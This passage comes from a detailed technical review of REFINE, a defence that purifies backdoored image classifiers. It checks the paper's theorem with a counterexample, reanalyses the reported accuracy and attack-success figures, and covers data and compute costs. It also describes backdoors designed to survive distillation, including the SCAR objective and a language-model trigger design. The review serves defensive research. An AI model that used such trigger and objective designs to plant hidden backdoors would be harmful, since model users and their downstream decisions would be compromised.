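Even a correct upper bound would support only part of the argument. It would show that a defence which barely moves the distribution of scores can't change the predictions much. But a higher bound only allows the predictions to change more, and doesn't force them to.

The bound is also wrong as stated, which a small counterexample shows. The example appears in neither paper, but anyone can check it by hand. Take a model with two classes and two equally likely inputs, A and B:

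F(A) = (0.9, 0.1) and F(B) = (0.1, 0.9).

Suppose the transformation swaps them, so that T(A) = B and T(B) = A. Both before and after the swap, half of the outputs are (0.9, 0.1) and half are (0.1, 0.9). The distribution of the raw scores behind these probabilities is also unchanged, so W₁ = 0.

The constant α is 2 in this example, because B has an overall probability of one half but is certain to result from A. The right side of the theorem is therefore 2 · 2 · √2 · 0 = 0. Yet both predictions have flipped, and the average distance on the left is √(0.8² + 0.8²), or about 1.13, which exceeds the theorem's bound of 0.

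The error is in how the proof handles two class indices. For each pair of an original and a processed input, the proof defines k⁺ as the class whose probability falls most and k⁻ as the class whose probability rises most. When A becomes B, k⁺ is class 1 and k⁻ is class 2, but the two swap when B becomes A.

The proof then splits the average over pairs into separate averages over the original and processed inputs. This is valid only if k⁺ and k⁻ are the same classes for every pair, and in general they are not. With the indices held fixed, the two swaps in the example contribute 1.6 and −1.6, so these large changes cancel to zero.

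The lemma in *Voice2Series* fails a similar test. If both inputs come from the same distribution, W₁ is zero, so the lemma would require any two inputs to receive identical predictions. With A and B, a random pair contains different inputs half the time, and the average distance is about 0.57.

The swap resembles what REFINE is supposed to do with clean images. CIFAR-10 has equally many images in each class, so about a tenth of a good model's outputs fall in each class. A successful U-Net makes the frozen model classify cats as "airplane", ships as "cat" and airplanes as "ship", and reassigns the other seven classes similarly. Each class still gets about a tenth of the outputs, so their overall distribution could stay almost the same while the frozen model's prediction changes for nearly every image.

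The constant α causes a separate problem. A trained U-Net is deterministic, so each original has exactly one processed version. If pixel values are continuous, the density Φ(x̃|x) is then concentrated at a single point, while Φ(x̃) is normally finite. Their ratio has no upper limit, so the bound is uninformative.

The bound is hardly more useful for real images, even though their pixels can take only a finite number of values. If there were only 50,000 possible images, all equally likely, and the U-Net gave each one a different output, α would be 50,000. Two lists of class probabilities can never be more than √2 apart, so with ten classes the bound would be tighter than that only if W₁ were below about 0.0000045.

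### What remains of the argument

A related inequality does hold, and it needs no α. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance over all possible ways of pairing the points of one distribution with those of the other. A defence pairs each original with its processed version, which is one of these ways, so

W₁(μ, μ̃) ≤ E ‖f(x) − f(T(x))‖₂,

where *f* gives the raw scores. A defence that moves the overall distribution of scores a long way must therefore change the scores of individual images by at least that much on average. This fits the intuition of Chen and colleagues better than their own theorem does, because here a large distance really does force a large change.

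The new scores may still lead to the wrong class, and they can differ greatly from the old scores even if the labels stay the same. For example, a perfect purifier with unchanged labels would change the prediction for every triggered frog image from "automobile" back to "frog" without affecting clean frog images. The scores of triggered images would change a great deal without any loss of accuracy. Existing defences fall short of this because they don't know what the trigger is. That lack of knowledge causes the trade-off, which doesn't depend on Theorem 1.

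REFINE can work without the theorem, because the case for the remapping depends only on the training objective, which rewards copying when the labels stay the same and penalises it when they change. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not guarantee accuracy on clean images, which is why they include the cross-entropy loss. They also acknowledge that REFINE is not theoretically guaranteed to work and that a more advanced attack might get around it.

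A simpler explanation for why triggers disappear is that the backdoor is in the frozen model's weights and responds to a trigger in the picture that model receives. The U-Net starts from random weights and trains only on clean images, so it has had no opportunity to learn the trigger. A cat with a small patch in the corner still looks mostly like a cat, so the U-Net should produce roughly the same picture for it as for other cats. The same reasoning could apply to a rotated image. Unlike ZIP, REFINE does not have to preserve the scene's layout, including its angle.

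Chen and colleagues' images and feature plots for BadNets on CIFAR-10 fit this explanation. Clean and triggered images look very similar after the transformation, with no sign of the patch. In the frozen model's internal features for one class, clean and triggered images formed two separate clusters before the defence and a single mixed cluster afterwards. The researchers present these plots only for BadNets, whose small patch leaves most of the picture intact.

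If this explanation is right, the U-Net does much of the recognition itself. It has to distinguish cats from ships to produce a different image for each, and the contrastive loss pushes it to produce similar images for all cats. The training then resembles knowledge distillation, in which a new network learns to imitate the predictions of an existing one. A defender could instead train an ordinary classifier on the same pseudo-labels and stop using the suspect model. REFINE improves on that approach only to the extent that the frozen model can extract useful information from the transformed images that a newly trained classifier would miss.

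## What REFINE's experiments show

Chen and colleagues tested REFINE on networks they had backdoored themselves. For each attack in the main results, they trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and another on a 50-class subset of ImageNet with 500 training and 100 test images per class. Five of the seven attacks poisoned 10% of the training images, while Adaptive-Patch poisoned 1% on CIFAR-10 and 3% on ImageNet. Label-Consistent alters only images of the target class, and its poisoning rate was 25% on CIFAR-10 and 100% on ImageNet.

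### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The table gives BA and ASR with REFINE, in per cent. The "change" columns show the difference in BA from the undefended model, in percentage points.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 BA | Change | CIFAR-10 ASR | ImageNet BA | Change | ImageNet ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 90.43 | −0.81 | 0.78 | 66.27 | +0.85 | 1.81 |
| Blended | 89.85 | −1.19 | 1.73 | 66.59 | +0.44 | 1.11 |
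| WaNet | 90.33 | −0.82 | 0.97 | 66.23 | −0.88 | 1.36 |
| PhysicalBA | 90.82 | −2.95 | 1.69 | 67.11 | −4.53 | 1.97 |
| BATT | 90.54 | −1.94 | 1.21 | 66.19 | −1.57 | 2.71 |
| Label-Consistent | 90.97 | −1.15 | 0.80 | 66.43 | −1.01 | 0 |
| Adaptive-Patch | 90.30 | −1.04 | 0.81 | 66.99 | +0.23 | 1.48 |

REFINE kept the attack success rate below 3% in all fourteen cases. None of the six other defences tested kept it below 10% in every case. On CIFAR-10, REFINE lowered benign accuracy by less than 3 percentage points for every attack.

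Each row appears to come from a single run, but other experiments in the paper repeat the BadNets test on newly trained CIFAR-10 models. REFINE lowered BA by 0.7 to 1.1 points in those tests and left an ASR of 0.7% to 1.1%, so at least the CIFAR-10 BadNets row is stable.

An outside rerun is also consistent with REFINE's reported results. In April 2025, the blogger behind *论文复现* ran the released code on a CIFAR-10 model with a BadNets backdoor. Benign accuracy (BA) fell from 91.4% to 90.2%, and attack success rate (ASR) fell from 100% to 0.78%, or 70 of 8,960 triggered images. The rerun is minor support because it covers one attack and uses the original code.

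The log of that rerun shows BA rising by 1.2 points, from 88.97%, in the last of the 150 passes through the training images. The learning rate was still almost two thirds of its starting value, so the U-Net had not settled. A gap in BA of about one point between two single runs may therefore reflect only when training stopped.

BA with REFINE also varies by only about one point across the attacks on each dataset, whereas the undefended models range from 91.04% to 93.77% on CIFAR-10 and from 65.42% to 71.64% on ImageNet. The undefended PhysicalBA model was the most accurate on both datasets, probably because its training included shifted and shrunken images, and REFINE reduced its accuracy the most. The U-Net, which has the same design and training each time, seems to determine BA under REFINE more than the frozen model does. BTI-DBF, which tries to leave clean images unchanged, did not lower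 the PhysicalBA model's BA on ImageNet.

### The claim that clean accuracy improves

Chen and colleagues write that BA "even improves" on ImageNet, and attribute this to the depth that the U-Net adds to the model. In their table, BA rose for only three of the seven attacks, by the equivalent of about 12 to 42 of the 5,000 test images. It fell for the other four, and the average change over all seven was a loss of 0.9 points. Added depth can't be the whole explanation, because BA fell by 4.5 points for PhysicalBA, where the U-Net adds the same layers, and fell for every attack on CIFAR-10.

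Clearer gains appear in the tests on three other kinds of network, all on CIFAR-10. Each cell shows the range over the seven attacks.

| Network | BA without defence | BA with REFINE | Change in BA | ASR with REFINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 91.04 to 93.77 | 89.85 to 90.97 | −2.95 to −0.81 | 0.78 to 1.73 |
| VGG-16 | 86.45 to 88.40 | 87.34 to 89.62 | +0.45 to +1.77 | 0.81 to 2.30 |
| DenseNet-121 | 86.34 to 86.90 | 87.33 to 88.82 | +0.64 to +2.15 | 0.11 to 1.84 |
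| Vision transformer (ViT) | 66.01 to 68.66 | 72.75 to 80.36 | +4.09 to +12.97 | 1.60 to 3.35 |

For a ViT (a network that cuts an image into patches and processes them as a sequence) with the BadNets backdoor, BA rose nine points, from 66.98% to 75.97%. This is odd, because the U-Net learns from the ViT's own predictions and every image still has to pass through the ViT.

One reason is that the ViT had a lot of room to improve. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, reports 96.56% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a ViT without a backdoor. That ViT was probably pretrained on a much larger set of images, since transformers tend to do poorly when trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 small images. Chen and colleagues don't mention pretraining theirs.

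The pseudo-labels may explain how the U-Net could use that room. They are generally only about as accurate as the suspect model is on the defender's images, but in these experiments those images were the CIFAR-10 training set, which the suspect model had already learned from. A network usually classifies almost all of its own training images correctly. In the log of the rerun, the ResNet-18's loss on training batches was about 0.002 at the end, which means a probability of about 99.8% for the label it was trained on. Its loss on clean test images was 0.30.

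BadNets had replaced a tenth of these images with triggered versions. If the model classified the clean originals of that tenth as accurately as it classified test images, about 99% of all its pseudo-labels were correct. Similarly, a ViT with a BA of 67% may have memorised far more than 67% of its training labels. The U-Net would then learn from more accurate labels than the ViT could produce for new images. The U-Net's convolutional layers are also well suited to small images.

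This account fits the table, where the weakest network gained the most accuracy and the strongest lost some. But the frozen network still matters, because otherwise the ViT would have ended up near 90% like the ResNet-18. Perhaps the ViT memorised fewer labels, or passed a less useful training signal back to the U-Net.

If the account is right, a defender with new images would get a smaller gain, and the main BA figures for ResNet-18 are also somewhat optimistic. Under the paper's threat model, the defender has only images from the same distribution as the training data, which need not be the training images.

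It would also help to know how well an ordinary classifier performs when trained on the same pseudo-labels. In the paper's black-box test, which comes close to this comparison, a new ResNet-18 trained to imitate a suspect ResNet-50 reached a BA above 90% without a U-Net.

### Removing the remapping or the contrastive loss

Chen and colleagues also tested ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, leaving out the label remapping and the contrastive loss one at a time. The first four columns of figures give BA and the last four give ASR, in per cent.

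| Attack | BA, no defence | BA, no remapping | BA, no contrastive loss | BA, full REFINE | ASR, no defence | ASR, no remapping | ASR, no contrastive loss | ASR, full REFINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.70 | 91.23 | 89.26 | 90.92 | 100 | 70.76 | 1.43 | 0.68 |
| Blended | 91.10 | 90.59 | 90.38 | 90.65 | 98.76 | 75.30 | 0.10 | 0.51 |
| WaNet | 91.09 | 91.03 | 89.08 | 90.45 | 99.98 | 99.53 | 1.45 | 0.88 |
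| PhysicalBA | 93.59 | 92.86 | 88.63 | 90.92 | 100 | 1.60 | 1.97 | 1.36 |
| BATT | 92.43 | 91.67 | 88.82 | 90.89 | 99.91 | 72.46 | 5.87 | 1.97 |
| Label-Consistent | 92.30 | 91.88 | 90.37 | 90.57 | 99.74 | 69.15 | 0.59 | 1.25 |
| Adaptive-Patch | 90.54 | 89.77 | 88.06 | 90.17 | 100 | 62.94 | 0.32 | 0.27 |

Without the remapping, BA stayed within 0.8 points of the undefended model, but the backdoor still worked on most triggered images in six of the seven attacks. One would expect roughly this from a U-Net that has learned to copy its input with small errors. Those errors break some patches and overlays but hardly any WaNet triggers, perhaps because a smooth warp does not depend on fine detail.

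PhysicalBA is an exception. Its ASR fell to 1.60% without the remapping, which is surprising because its designers hardened it against small changes to the image. Chen and colleagues do not comment on the figure, but ShrinkPad also did unexpectedly well against this attack in the main tests, so the PhysicalBA backdoor in these experiments may have been more fragile than it should have been.

Removing the contrastive loss from REFINE lowered BA by 0.2 to 2.3 points, with an average drop of 1.4. Several of these drops are no larger than the change between two passes in the rerun, but BA fell in all seven comparisons, so the effect is probably real. ASR changed little except for BATT, where it rose from 1.97% to 5.87%.

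The weight of the contrastive loss, λ, made almost no difference. BA against BadNets stayed between 90.6% and 91.0% for λ from 0.2 to 1.0. The width of the U-Net mattered slightly more. BA was 89.49% with 32 channels in the first layer and 91.07% with 80, though the two widths in between did not follow a steady trend.

Chen and colleagues also suggest combining REFINE with methods that repair the model. In their one test of this, they fine-tuned a BadNets model before applying REFINE and got a BA of 90.42% and an ASR of 0.87%. REFINE alone had reached 90.50% and 1.05% on a model that started with the same BA and ASR, so fine-tuning brought no noticeable improvement.

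### Why a low ASR means less after remapping

Once the labels are remapped, a trigger that survives still gives the image a wrong label but no longer counts as a success for the attacker. The drop in ASR from 70.76% to 0.68% for BadNets therefore doesn't prove that the remapping makes the U-Net remove triggers.

If the U-Net in full REFINE let through 70.76% of BadNets triggers, the same share as the U-Net without the remapping, none of those images would receive the target label. The measured ASR would be about 0.3%, all from ordinary errors on the remaining images. The ablation therefore shows that the remapping stops the attacker from choosing the label, but not how often REFINE recovers the correct one.

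A low ASR can mean little when clean accuracy is also low. After the first of 150 passes in the log in *论文复现*, ASR had fallen from 100% to 5.0%, but the defended model classified only 41.6% of clean images correctly.

PA, an established measure, would settle this question. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), a survey of methods for removing backdoors, calls it recovery accuracy and reports it alongside ASR. *BackdoorBench* calls it robust accuracy. Across the defences in that benchmark, more of the triggered images tended to end up in a wrong class other than the target when the dataset had more classes, so PA would be especially useful for the 50-class ImageNet subset.

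The benchmark also has two summary scores, which show how much can depend on this choice. Its defence effectiveness rate uses the drops in ASR and in clean accuracy:

DER = ½ · [ max(0, drop in ASR) − max(0, drop in BA) + 1 ].

REFINE's DER against BadNets in the main CIFAR-10 test is ½ · (0.9922 − 0.0081 + 1), or about 0.992 out of 1. The robust improvement rate, RIR, replaces the drop in ASR with the rise in PA. PA was zero before the defence, since every triggered image received the target label. If REFINE raised PA to 90%, RIR would be about 0.95, but if every trigger still caused a misclassification, RIR would be about 0.50. DER would be close to 1 in both cases.

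Chen and colleagues' tables don't include PA or the share of triggered images given the remapped target label. *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests REFINE against eleven attacks but also reports only clean accuracy and ASR. The instructions Chen and colleagues published with their code contain no results.

The code in *论文复现* counts the triggered images that are given the remapped target label but does not log the count, which would come very close to showing whether the triggers survived. In the rerun, the target was class 0, "airplane", which the remapping turned into class 5, "dog". About 11% of the triggered images should be labelled "dog" if no trigger survived, nearly all of them because they do show dogs, and 100% if every trigger survived. Adding one value to a line of the log would show which figure is closer to the truth. Measuring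 PA would take slightly more work, because the triggered test images carry the target label instead of their true one.

### Indirect evidence that most triggers disappear

Chen and colleagues' transformed images and feature plots are fairly good evidence that the U-Net removes the BadNets trigger. If the backdoor were still active, the triggered images should form their own cluster in the plots, as they did before the defence.

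There are no such pictures or plots for the other attacks. But the published ASR figures contain some information about them, because a surviving trigger would push ASR below its normal level. Even a model without a backdoor assigns some images to the target class by mistake. If its errors spread evenly over the wrong classes, and the backdoor still controls a share *s* of the triggered images, then

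ASR ≈ (1 − s) · (1 − BA) / (K − 1),

where K is the number of classes. With *s* = 0, REFINE's ASR should match the rate of ordinary errors, and with *s* = 1 it should be zero. This estimate does not appear in the paper, but the published tables contain everything it needs. The next table compares it with the reported ASR, averaged over the seven attacks.

| Network and dataset | Mean BA | ASR expected if no trigger survives | Mean reported ASR |
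|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 90.46 | 1.06 | 1.14 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 88.24 | 1.31 | 1.69 |
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | 88.35 | 1.29 | 1.15 |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 76.41 | 2.62 | 2.36 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet subset | 66.54 | 0.68 | 1.49 |

On CIFAR-10, the reported ASR is close to the estimate. The ViT makes about twice as many errors as the other networks, and its ASR is higher by a similar factor. On ImageNet, the reported ASR is twice the estimate, but with 50 classes it would not be surprising if the target class received twice its share of the errors. These figures are evidence against the possibility that REFINE generally leaves triggers effective and only relabels the output.

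These results do not determine PA, because a mixture of failures could produce the same ASR. If the backdoor controlled 60% of the triggered images and the model misclassified a quarter of the rest, ASR would be 1.1% and PA only 30%. However, such a mixture would have to match the ordinary error rate on four different networks by coincidence.

ASR is suspiciously low in a few cases that are obscured by the averages. For BATT on DenseNet-121, it was 0.11%, or about 10 of 9,000 images, when ordinary errors should have produced about 115. The other six attacks on that network had ASRs between 0.96% and 1.84%, so if they shared a target label, that label attracts a normal number of errors. ASR was also lower than expected for Blended without the contrastive loss (0.10% instead of about 1.07%) and for WaNet in the black-box test (0.04% instead of 1.4%). In all three cases, the trigger may well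 have survived on most images, leaving them with the wrong label. These triggers are a rotation, a faint overlay and a warp, and none of them appears in the pictures or feature plots.

The ASR of exactly 0 for Label-Consistent on ImageNet has another possible cause. The attack poisoned every training image of the target class, so the model was trained on no normal examples of that class and may hardly ever predict it for a clean image. The pseudo-labels would then almost never include the target class, and training would not push the U-Net to produce it. ASR would then be zero even if the trigger survived.

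## The data and computing time REFINE needs

REFINE's main CIFAR-10 results come from a U-Net trained on all 50,000 training images. Someone who has bought a classifier will rarely have that many suitable images, so Chen and colleagues also tested REFINE with less data, with data from another source, and without the model's weights. They also measured its computing time.

### Accuracy with fewer images

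One experiment used REFINE to defend a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor, with between 20% and 100% of the CIFAR-10 images. The undefended model had a BA of 92.31%. A separate experiment used 10% of the images to defend another BadNets model, which had a BA of 91.18% without the defence.

| Share of CIFAR-10 | Images | BA with REFINE | Change in BA | ASR with REFINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50,000 | 91.20 | −1.11 | 0.86 |
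| 80% | 40,000 | 90.22 | −2.09 | 1.05 |
| 60% | 30,000 | 89.53 | −2.78 | 1.21 |
| 40% | 20,000 | 87.81 | −4.50 | 1.11 |
| 20% | 10,000 | 83.93 | −8.38 | 2.21 |
| 10% | 5,000 | 78.02 | −13.16 | 2.90 |

With 20% of the data, the defended model makes twice as many mistakes on clean images as the undefended one, though Chen and colleagues call the decline up to that point "slight". With 10% of the data, BA also fell by 12 to 14 points for Blended, WaNet and PhysicalBA.

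ASR stayed below 3% throughout, and the extra mistakes alone would account for about all of its rise. If mistakes were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, ASR would rise from 1.0% with all the data to 2.4% with a tenth of it.

REFINE loses its advantage in clean accuracy well before the amount of data falls to zero. ShrinkPad, which needs no images, kept BA at 84.51% against BadNets, though with an ASR of 13.37%. BTI-DBF kept BA at 89.14%, and its designers used only 2,500 images, although these were labelled.

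Some of the loss may come from shorter training. Chen and colleagues don't mention going beyond the usual 150 passes for the smaller sets, so a tenth of the data would give the U-Net 3,000 weight updates instead of 29,000. In the *论文复现* rerun, BA still hadn't settled after 29,000 updates, so longer training might recover part of the 13 points.

The accuracy lost to other defences also depends on the amount of clean data. *TARE* (2026) examines fine-pruning, which deletes neurons and then briefly retrains the model. On a single backdoored ResNet-18, the reported loss varied by four points when only the amount of clean data changed. *TARE* treats 5% as the standard amount in the field, which would be 2,500 CIFAR-10 images. The REFINE paper has no result for so few. *Kill it with FIRE* (2026), which corrects a model's internal features while it runs, uses 100 clean images by default.

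### How unlabelled the images are

In these experiments, the suspect model supplied pseudo-labels for images it had already been trained on. Chen and colleagues' published code uses the same CIFAR-10 package to plant the backdoor and to train the defence.

If about 99% of the pseudo-labels were correct, as seems likely from the log of the rerun, only around 500 of the 50,000 were wrong. A model with a BA of 91% would misclassify about 4,500 of 50,000 new images. The defender never handles a label, but the U-Net still learns indirectly from the original labels because the model memorised them.

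*TARE* lists a related overlap, between the attacker's poisoned examples and the defender's clean ones, as one of the defects in its earlier experiments. The effect on REFINE would be easy to measure by training a backdoored model on half of CIFAR-10 and running REFINE twice, once with that half and once with the other. The difference in BA would show how much REFINE gains from images the model has memorised.

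### Images from another source

The closest published test uses CINIC-10, which has the same ten categories as CIFAR-10 but a different mix of images. With a U-Net trained on CINIC-10, REFINE had a BA of 88.39% and an ASR of 1.40% against BadNets. With CIFAR-10 images, it had reached a BA of 90.50% and an ASR of 1.05% on a model with the same undefended accuracy, so the change of data lowered BA by about two points. Chen and colleagues credit the pseudo-labels for the good result with CINIC-10, since the suspect model can label images from any source.

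The test is less demanding than it looks because CINIC-10 includes the CIFAR-10 images, which make up 60,000 of its 270,000 pictures. The rest are shrunken ImageNet photographs. The REFINE paper does not report how many images the researchers used or indicate that they removed the CIFAR-10 ones. The U-Net may therefore have had more images than in the main experiments, many of them from the model's own training set.

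Many buyers would struggle to find even roughly matching images. *Turning a Curse into a Blessing* notes that companies often train models on proprietary data, so it tries to reconstruct realistic training samples from the model instead. *SemPurify* says defenders in black-box settings rarely meet REFINE's data requirement, and it leaves REFINE out of its comparisons because of such assumptions. Chen and colleagues reply that generative models now make unlabelled images easy to get. They did not test this claim, which is plausible for frogs and ships but less so for medical scans or factory defects.

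### Reprogramming a model through a copy

Training the U-Net normally requires the suspect model's weights. For a defender who can only submit images and read the class scores, Chen and colleagues propose a version with four steps:

1. Submit unlabelled images to the black-box model F and record its scores.
2. Train a new network F_s, the surrogate, to give the same scores.
3. Train the U-Net with the surrogate in place of the original.
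4. Put the finished U-Net in front of the original model and apply the label remapping to its output.

The second step is knowledge distillation. It minimises the average squared difference between the two sets of scores over the dataset D:

L_distill = (1/|D|) · Σ_{x∈D} [F(x) − F_s(x)]².

They tested this on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50 as the black-box model and a ResNet-18 as the surrogate. The first four columns of figures give BA and the last four give ASR, both in per cent.

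| Attack | BA, original alone | BA, surrogate alone | BA, REFINE on surrogate | BA, REFINE on original | ASR, original alone | ASR, surrogate alone | ASR, REFINE on surrogate | ASR, REFINE on original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 90.60 | 91.20 | 88.21 | 88.17 | 100 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 0.36 |
| Blended | 91.08 | 90.69 | 88.34 | 87.75 | 96.94 | 2.23 | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| WaNet | 91.50 | 90.92 | 88.77 | 87.44 | 99.93 | 99.84 | 3.37 | 0.04 |
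| PhysicalBA | 93.61 | 92.21 | 90.18 | 89.84 | 100 | 2.56 | 1.52 | 2.23 |
| BATT | 93.24 | 92.76 | 90.86 | 89.21 | 99.89 | 4.30 | 2.01 | 3.72 |
| Label-Consistent | 91.95 | 91.53 | 89.04 | 88.69 | 93.06 | 1.11 | 0.87 | 1.05 |
| Adaptive-Patch | 90.15 | 90.36 | 88.41 | 87.91 | 100 | 1.57 | 0.32 | 0.44 |

BA fell by at most 1.7 points when the U-Net was moved from the surrogate to the original. This small drop is surprising because a person can't recognise anything in REFINE's transformed images, and the surrogate was trained to imitate the original only on ordinary photographs. The U-Net presumably transfers well because the two networks respond to similar features, much as an adversarial perturbation made for one network often works on another.

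The black-box version still loses more accuracy than the main one. Its BA fell by 3.3 points on average, compared with 1.4 in the main CIFAR-10 tests, although the defended network was different in those tests.

### Using the copy instead

Chen and colleagues do not compare the surrogate alone with REFINE on the original model, but the same table gives results for both. With no U-Net and no remapping, the surrogate had a BA 2.4 to 3.6 points higher than REFINE, and its ASR was below 5% for every attack except WaNet. A defender following the four steps has this surrogate after the second and could stop there. The surrogate is also the smaller network, and using it requires no further queries to the supplier's model.

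The surrogate's low ASR is also easier to interpret than REFINE's, because the surrogate keeps the original class names. Its ASR of 1.24% for BadNets means the trigger has almost no effect, whereas REFINE's 0.36% could result from remapping alone. For PhysicalBA and BATT, the surrogate's ASR is three to five times what ordinary errors would produce, so a trace of those backdoors may have carried over.

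Distillation usually removes a backdoor because the copy learns only from clean images, not from the original's response to a trigger. WaNet is an exception, with an ASR of 99.84% in the surrogate. *INK* (2023) offers a possible explanation. It studies backdoors with natural triggers, which can be at least as effective in a distilled copy as in the original. A backdoored model can mislabel the images used for distillation, and the copy then learns the backdoor from those labels. WaNet might spread in this way if some ordinary photographs happen to resemble warped ones.

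REFINE is not clearly effective against WaNet either, since its suspiciously low ASR of 0.04% on the original suggests that the trigger survived. The defender has the surrogate's weights, so testing the surrogate with trigger inversion may be a better option. BTI-DBF reduced WaNet's ASR to 4.37% on CIFAR-10 in the main experiments.

Copying does well here partly because a ResNet-18 can learn CIFAR-10 from 50,000 images. The case for reprogramming is stronger when the supplier trained a large model on millions of private photographs and the defender has only a few thousand. A new network would have to learn from those alone, while REFINE can still use what the frozen model has learned. However, the 13-point loss with 5,000 images is not encouraging, and the REFINE paper doesn't test distillation with the same small set. The published figures favour copying for a defender who has plenty of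 suitable images and doesn't need to keep the original model.

### Backdoors designed to survive copying

An attacker who expects the defender to copy the model can design a backdoor that passes to the copy. De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, found that earlier backdoors in language models mostly do not pass to distilled copies, and then built one that does. Its trigger combines several words or word fragments that each occur often in the texts a defender is likely to use. Training on texts that contain these parts is enough for the copy to learn the backdoor.

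Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Taught Well Learned Ill*, describe a more awkward case, a backdoor that is inactive in the original and becomes active only in the copy. Yukun Chen, its first author, is also the first author of the REFINE paper. The attack, called SCAR, adjusts the original model F_t so as to minimise

CE(F_t(x), y) + α·CE(F_t(G(x)), y) + β·CE(F_s(x), y) + γ·CE(F_s(G(x)), y_t),

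averaged over the training images. CE is the cross-entropy loss, G adds the trigger, *y* is the true label, y_t is the target label, and α, β and γ are weights. F_s is a simulated copy that learns by imitating F_t on clean images.

The first two terms train the original to classify images correctly with or without the trigger. The other two train it so that its copy is accurate on clean images but assigns triggered ones to the target label. The attacker can't train the defender's copy directly, so SCAR works out how each change to the original would affect a copy trained from it.

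Such an original model can pass a backdoor test, and someone who distilled it as a precaution would introduce the backdoor they wanted to avoid. *Taught Well Learned Ill* therefore recommends testing every distilled model, even if the original seemed safe.

REFINE might also be exposed to this kind of attack, because its U-Net learns from the suspect model's predictions. The main version uses only the top class for each image, not the full list of scores, so the attack can pass on less information. A defender could also limit this information by distilling a copy from top classes alone. Neither paper tests these possibilities.

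### Training and running times

Chen and colleagues timed three defences on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and one RTX 3090 graphics card. REFINE took 36.70 minutes, BTI-DBF 15.49 and BDMAE 39.67. REFINE's U-Net had 32 channels in its first layer, the narrowest of the four widths they tried, so a wider one would presumably take longer. Once trained, REFINE processed 10,000 images in 6.31 seconds, about 0.6 milliseconds each.

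These figures contradict the paper's claim elsewhere that REFINE's overhead is "significantly lower" than that of defences based on inversion or generative models. REFINE took 2.4 times as long as BTI-DBF, the only inversion method timed, and just 7% less time than BDMAE. The paper also describes the overhead as on par with existing methods, which fits the figures better.

The comparison with BDMAE also mixes two kinds of computing time. BDMAE uses an autoencoder that is already trained, so its 39.67 minutes are probably the time to clean the 10,000 test images, or 0.24 seconds each. *SemPurify* reports a similar 0.21 seconds on different hardware. BDMAE needs this time for every new image, while REFINE is trained once.

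In the rerun by the blogger behind *论文复现*, training REFINE took 43 minutes on a newer RTX 4090. Training the backdoored ResNet-18 took three and a half hours in the same post, but most of that time probably went on loading images. According to the log, the ResNet-18 training spent 1.6 milliseconds on each image, whereas REFINE spent 0.34, even though REFINE runs each image through the same ResNet-18 twice and through a U-Net as well. The difference in training time is therefore weak support for the view of Chen and colleagues that REFINE takes little computing time compared with training a network from scratch. With efficient loading, training a new ResNet-18 for the same number of passes should take no longer than training REFINE.

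### When the training pays off

Restoration methods need no training for the task, but they are slow on each image. *SemPurify* includes timings for 50 Imagenette pictures of 256×256 pixels on one A100, a data-centre graphics card. REFINE's training pays for itself after

N = training time / (restoration time per image − REFINE's time per image).

The table gives two estimates from this formula. The first uses REFINE's measured times on CIFAR-10. These come from a slower card, which favours the restoration methods, but also from much smaller images, which favours REFINE. The second assumes that REFINE's times grow in proportion to the number of pixels, in which case training on the 25,000 images in the ImageNet subset would take about 15 hours on the RTX 3090. DataElixir is another defence that restores images with a diffusion model.

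| Defence | Seconds per image | Images to break even, CIFAR-10 times | Images to break even, scaled to ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDMAE | 0.21 | 11,000 | 300,000 |
| SemPurify | 0.51 | 4,300 | 110,000 |
| ZIP | 1.04 | 2,100 | 53,000 |
| SampDetox | 12.21 | 180 | 4,400 |
| DataElixir | 15.29 | 140 | 3,500 |

A camera that classifies one image per second would reach SemPurify's break-even point after 72 minutes by the first estimate and 31 hours by the second. REFINE's training time therefore matters little for any system in constant use. A researcher who wants to check only a few hundred pictures would use less computing time by restoring them with BDMAE, ZIP or SemPurify.

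The delay for each image may matter more than the total time. A car can hardly wait half a second for each road sign, let alone twelve seconds. REFINE should be much faster, although a single image would take longer than its 0.6 milliseconds, which is an average over 10,000 images, probably processed in large batches. SemPurify also needs 5.8 gigabytes of graphics memory, compared with 0.5 for BDMAE.

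However, some defences are fast without training. ShrinkPad takes under 5 milliseconds per image. Xu, Yang and colleagues report 12.5 milliseconds on an A100 for PRISM, which compares the suspect model's answer with that of an independent vision-language model and needs no clean training images.

A new suspect model normally requires training a new U-Net. The black-box results suggest an exception when a supplier updates a model only slightly. If a U-Net trained on a ResNet-18 works with the ResNet-50 that the ResNet-18 imitates, an old U-Net may well work with the next version of the same network.

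## Independent tests and attacks on reprogrammed models

The PRISM paper (Xu, Yang et al., ICML 2026) contains the largest outside test of REFINE. It compares PRISM, the defence it proposes, with eight existing ones against eleven attacks. REFINE did better overall than the other seven existing defences but failed against two attacks that change only the labels of the training images. Other recent work describes backdoors that could also make REFINE fail, including one that stays inactive until the victim reprograms the model.

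### REFINE's results in the PRISM experiments

The suspect models were PreActResNet-18 networks, a variant of ResNet-18. For most attacks, Xu, Yang and colleagues poisoned 5% of the CIFAR-10 images and 1% of the traffic-sign images in GTSRB. Each cell gives BA, then ASR, in per cent.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, no defence | CIFAR-10, REFINE | GTSRB, no defence | GTSRB, REFINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 92.3 / 87.9 | 90.7 / 1.7 | 98.5 / 91.4 | 97.9 / 0.1 |
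| Blended | 93.6 / 99.4 | 91.6 / 2.9 | 98.4 / 93.4 | 98.3 / 0.1 |
| WaNet | 91.1 / 94.1 | 82.9 / 2.2 | 98.6 / 70.7 | 97.4 / 1.3 |
| BppAttack | 91.5 / 99.4 | 90.3 / 1.1 | 98.4 / 75.3 | 97.7 / 0.1 |
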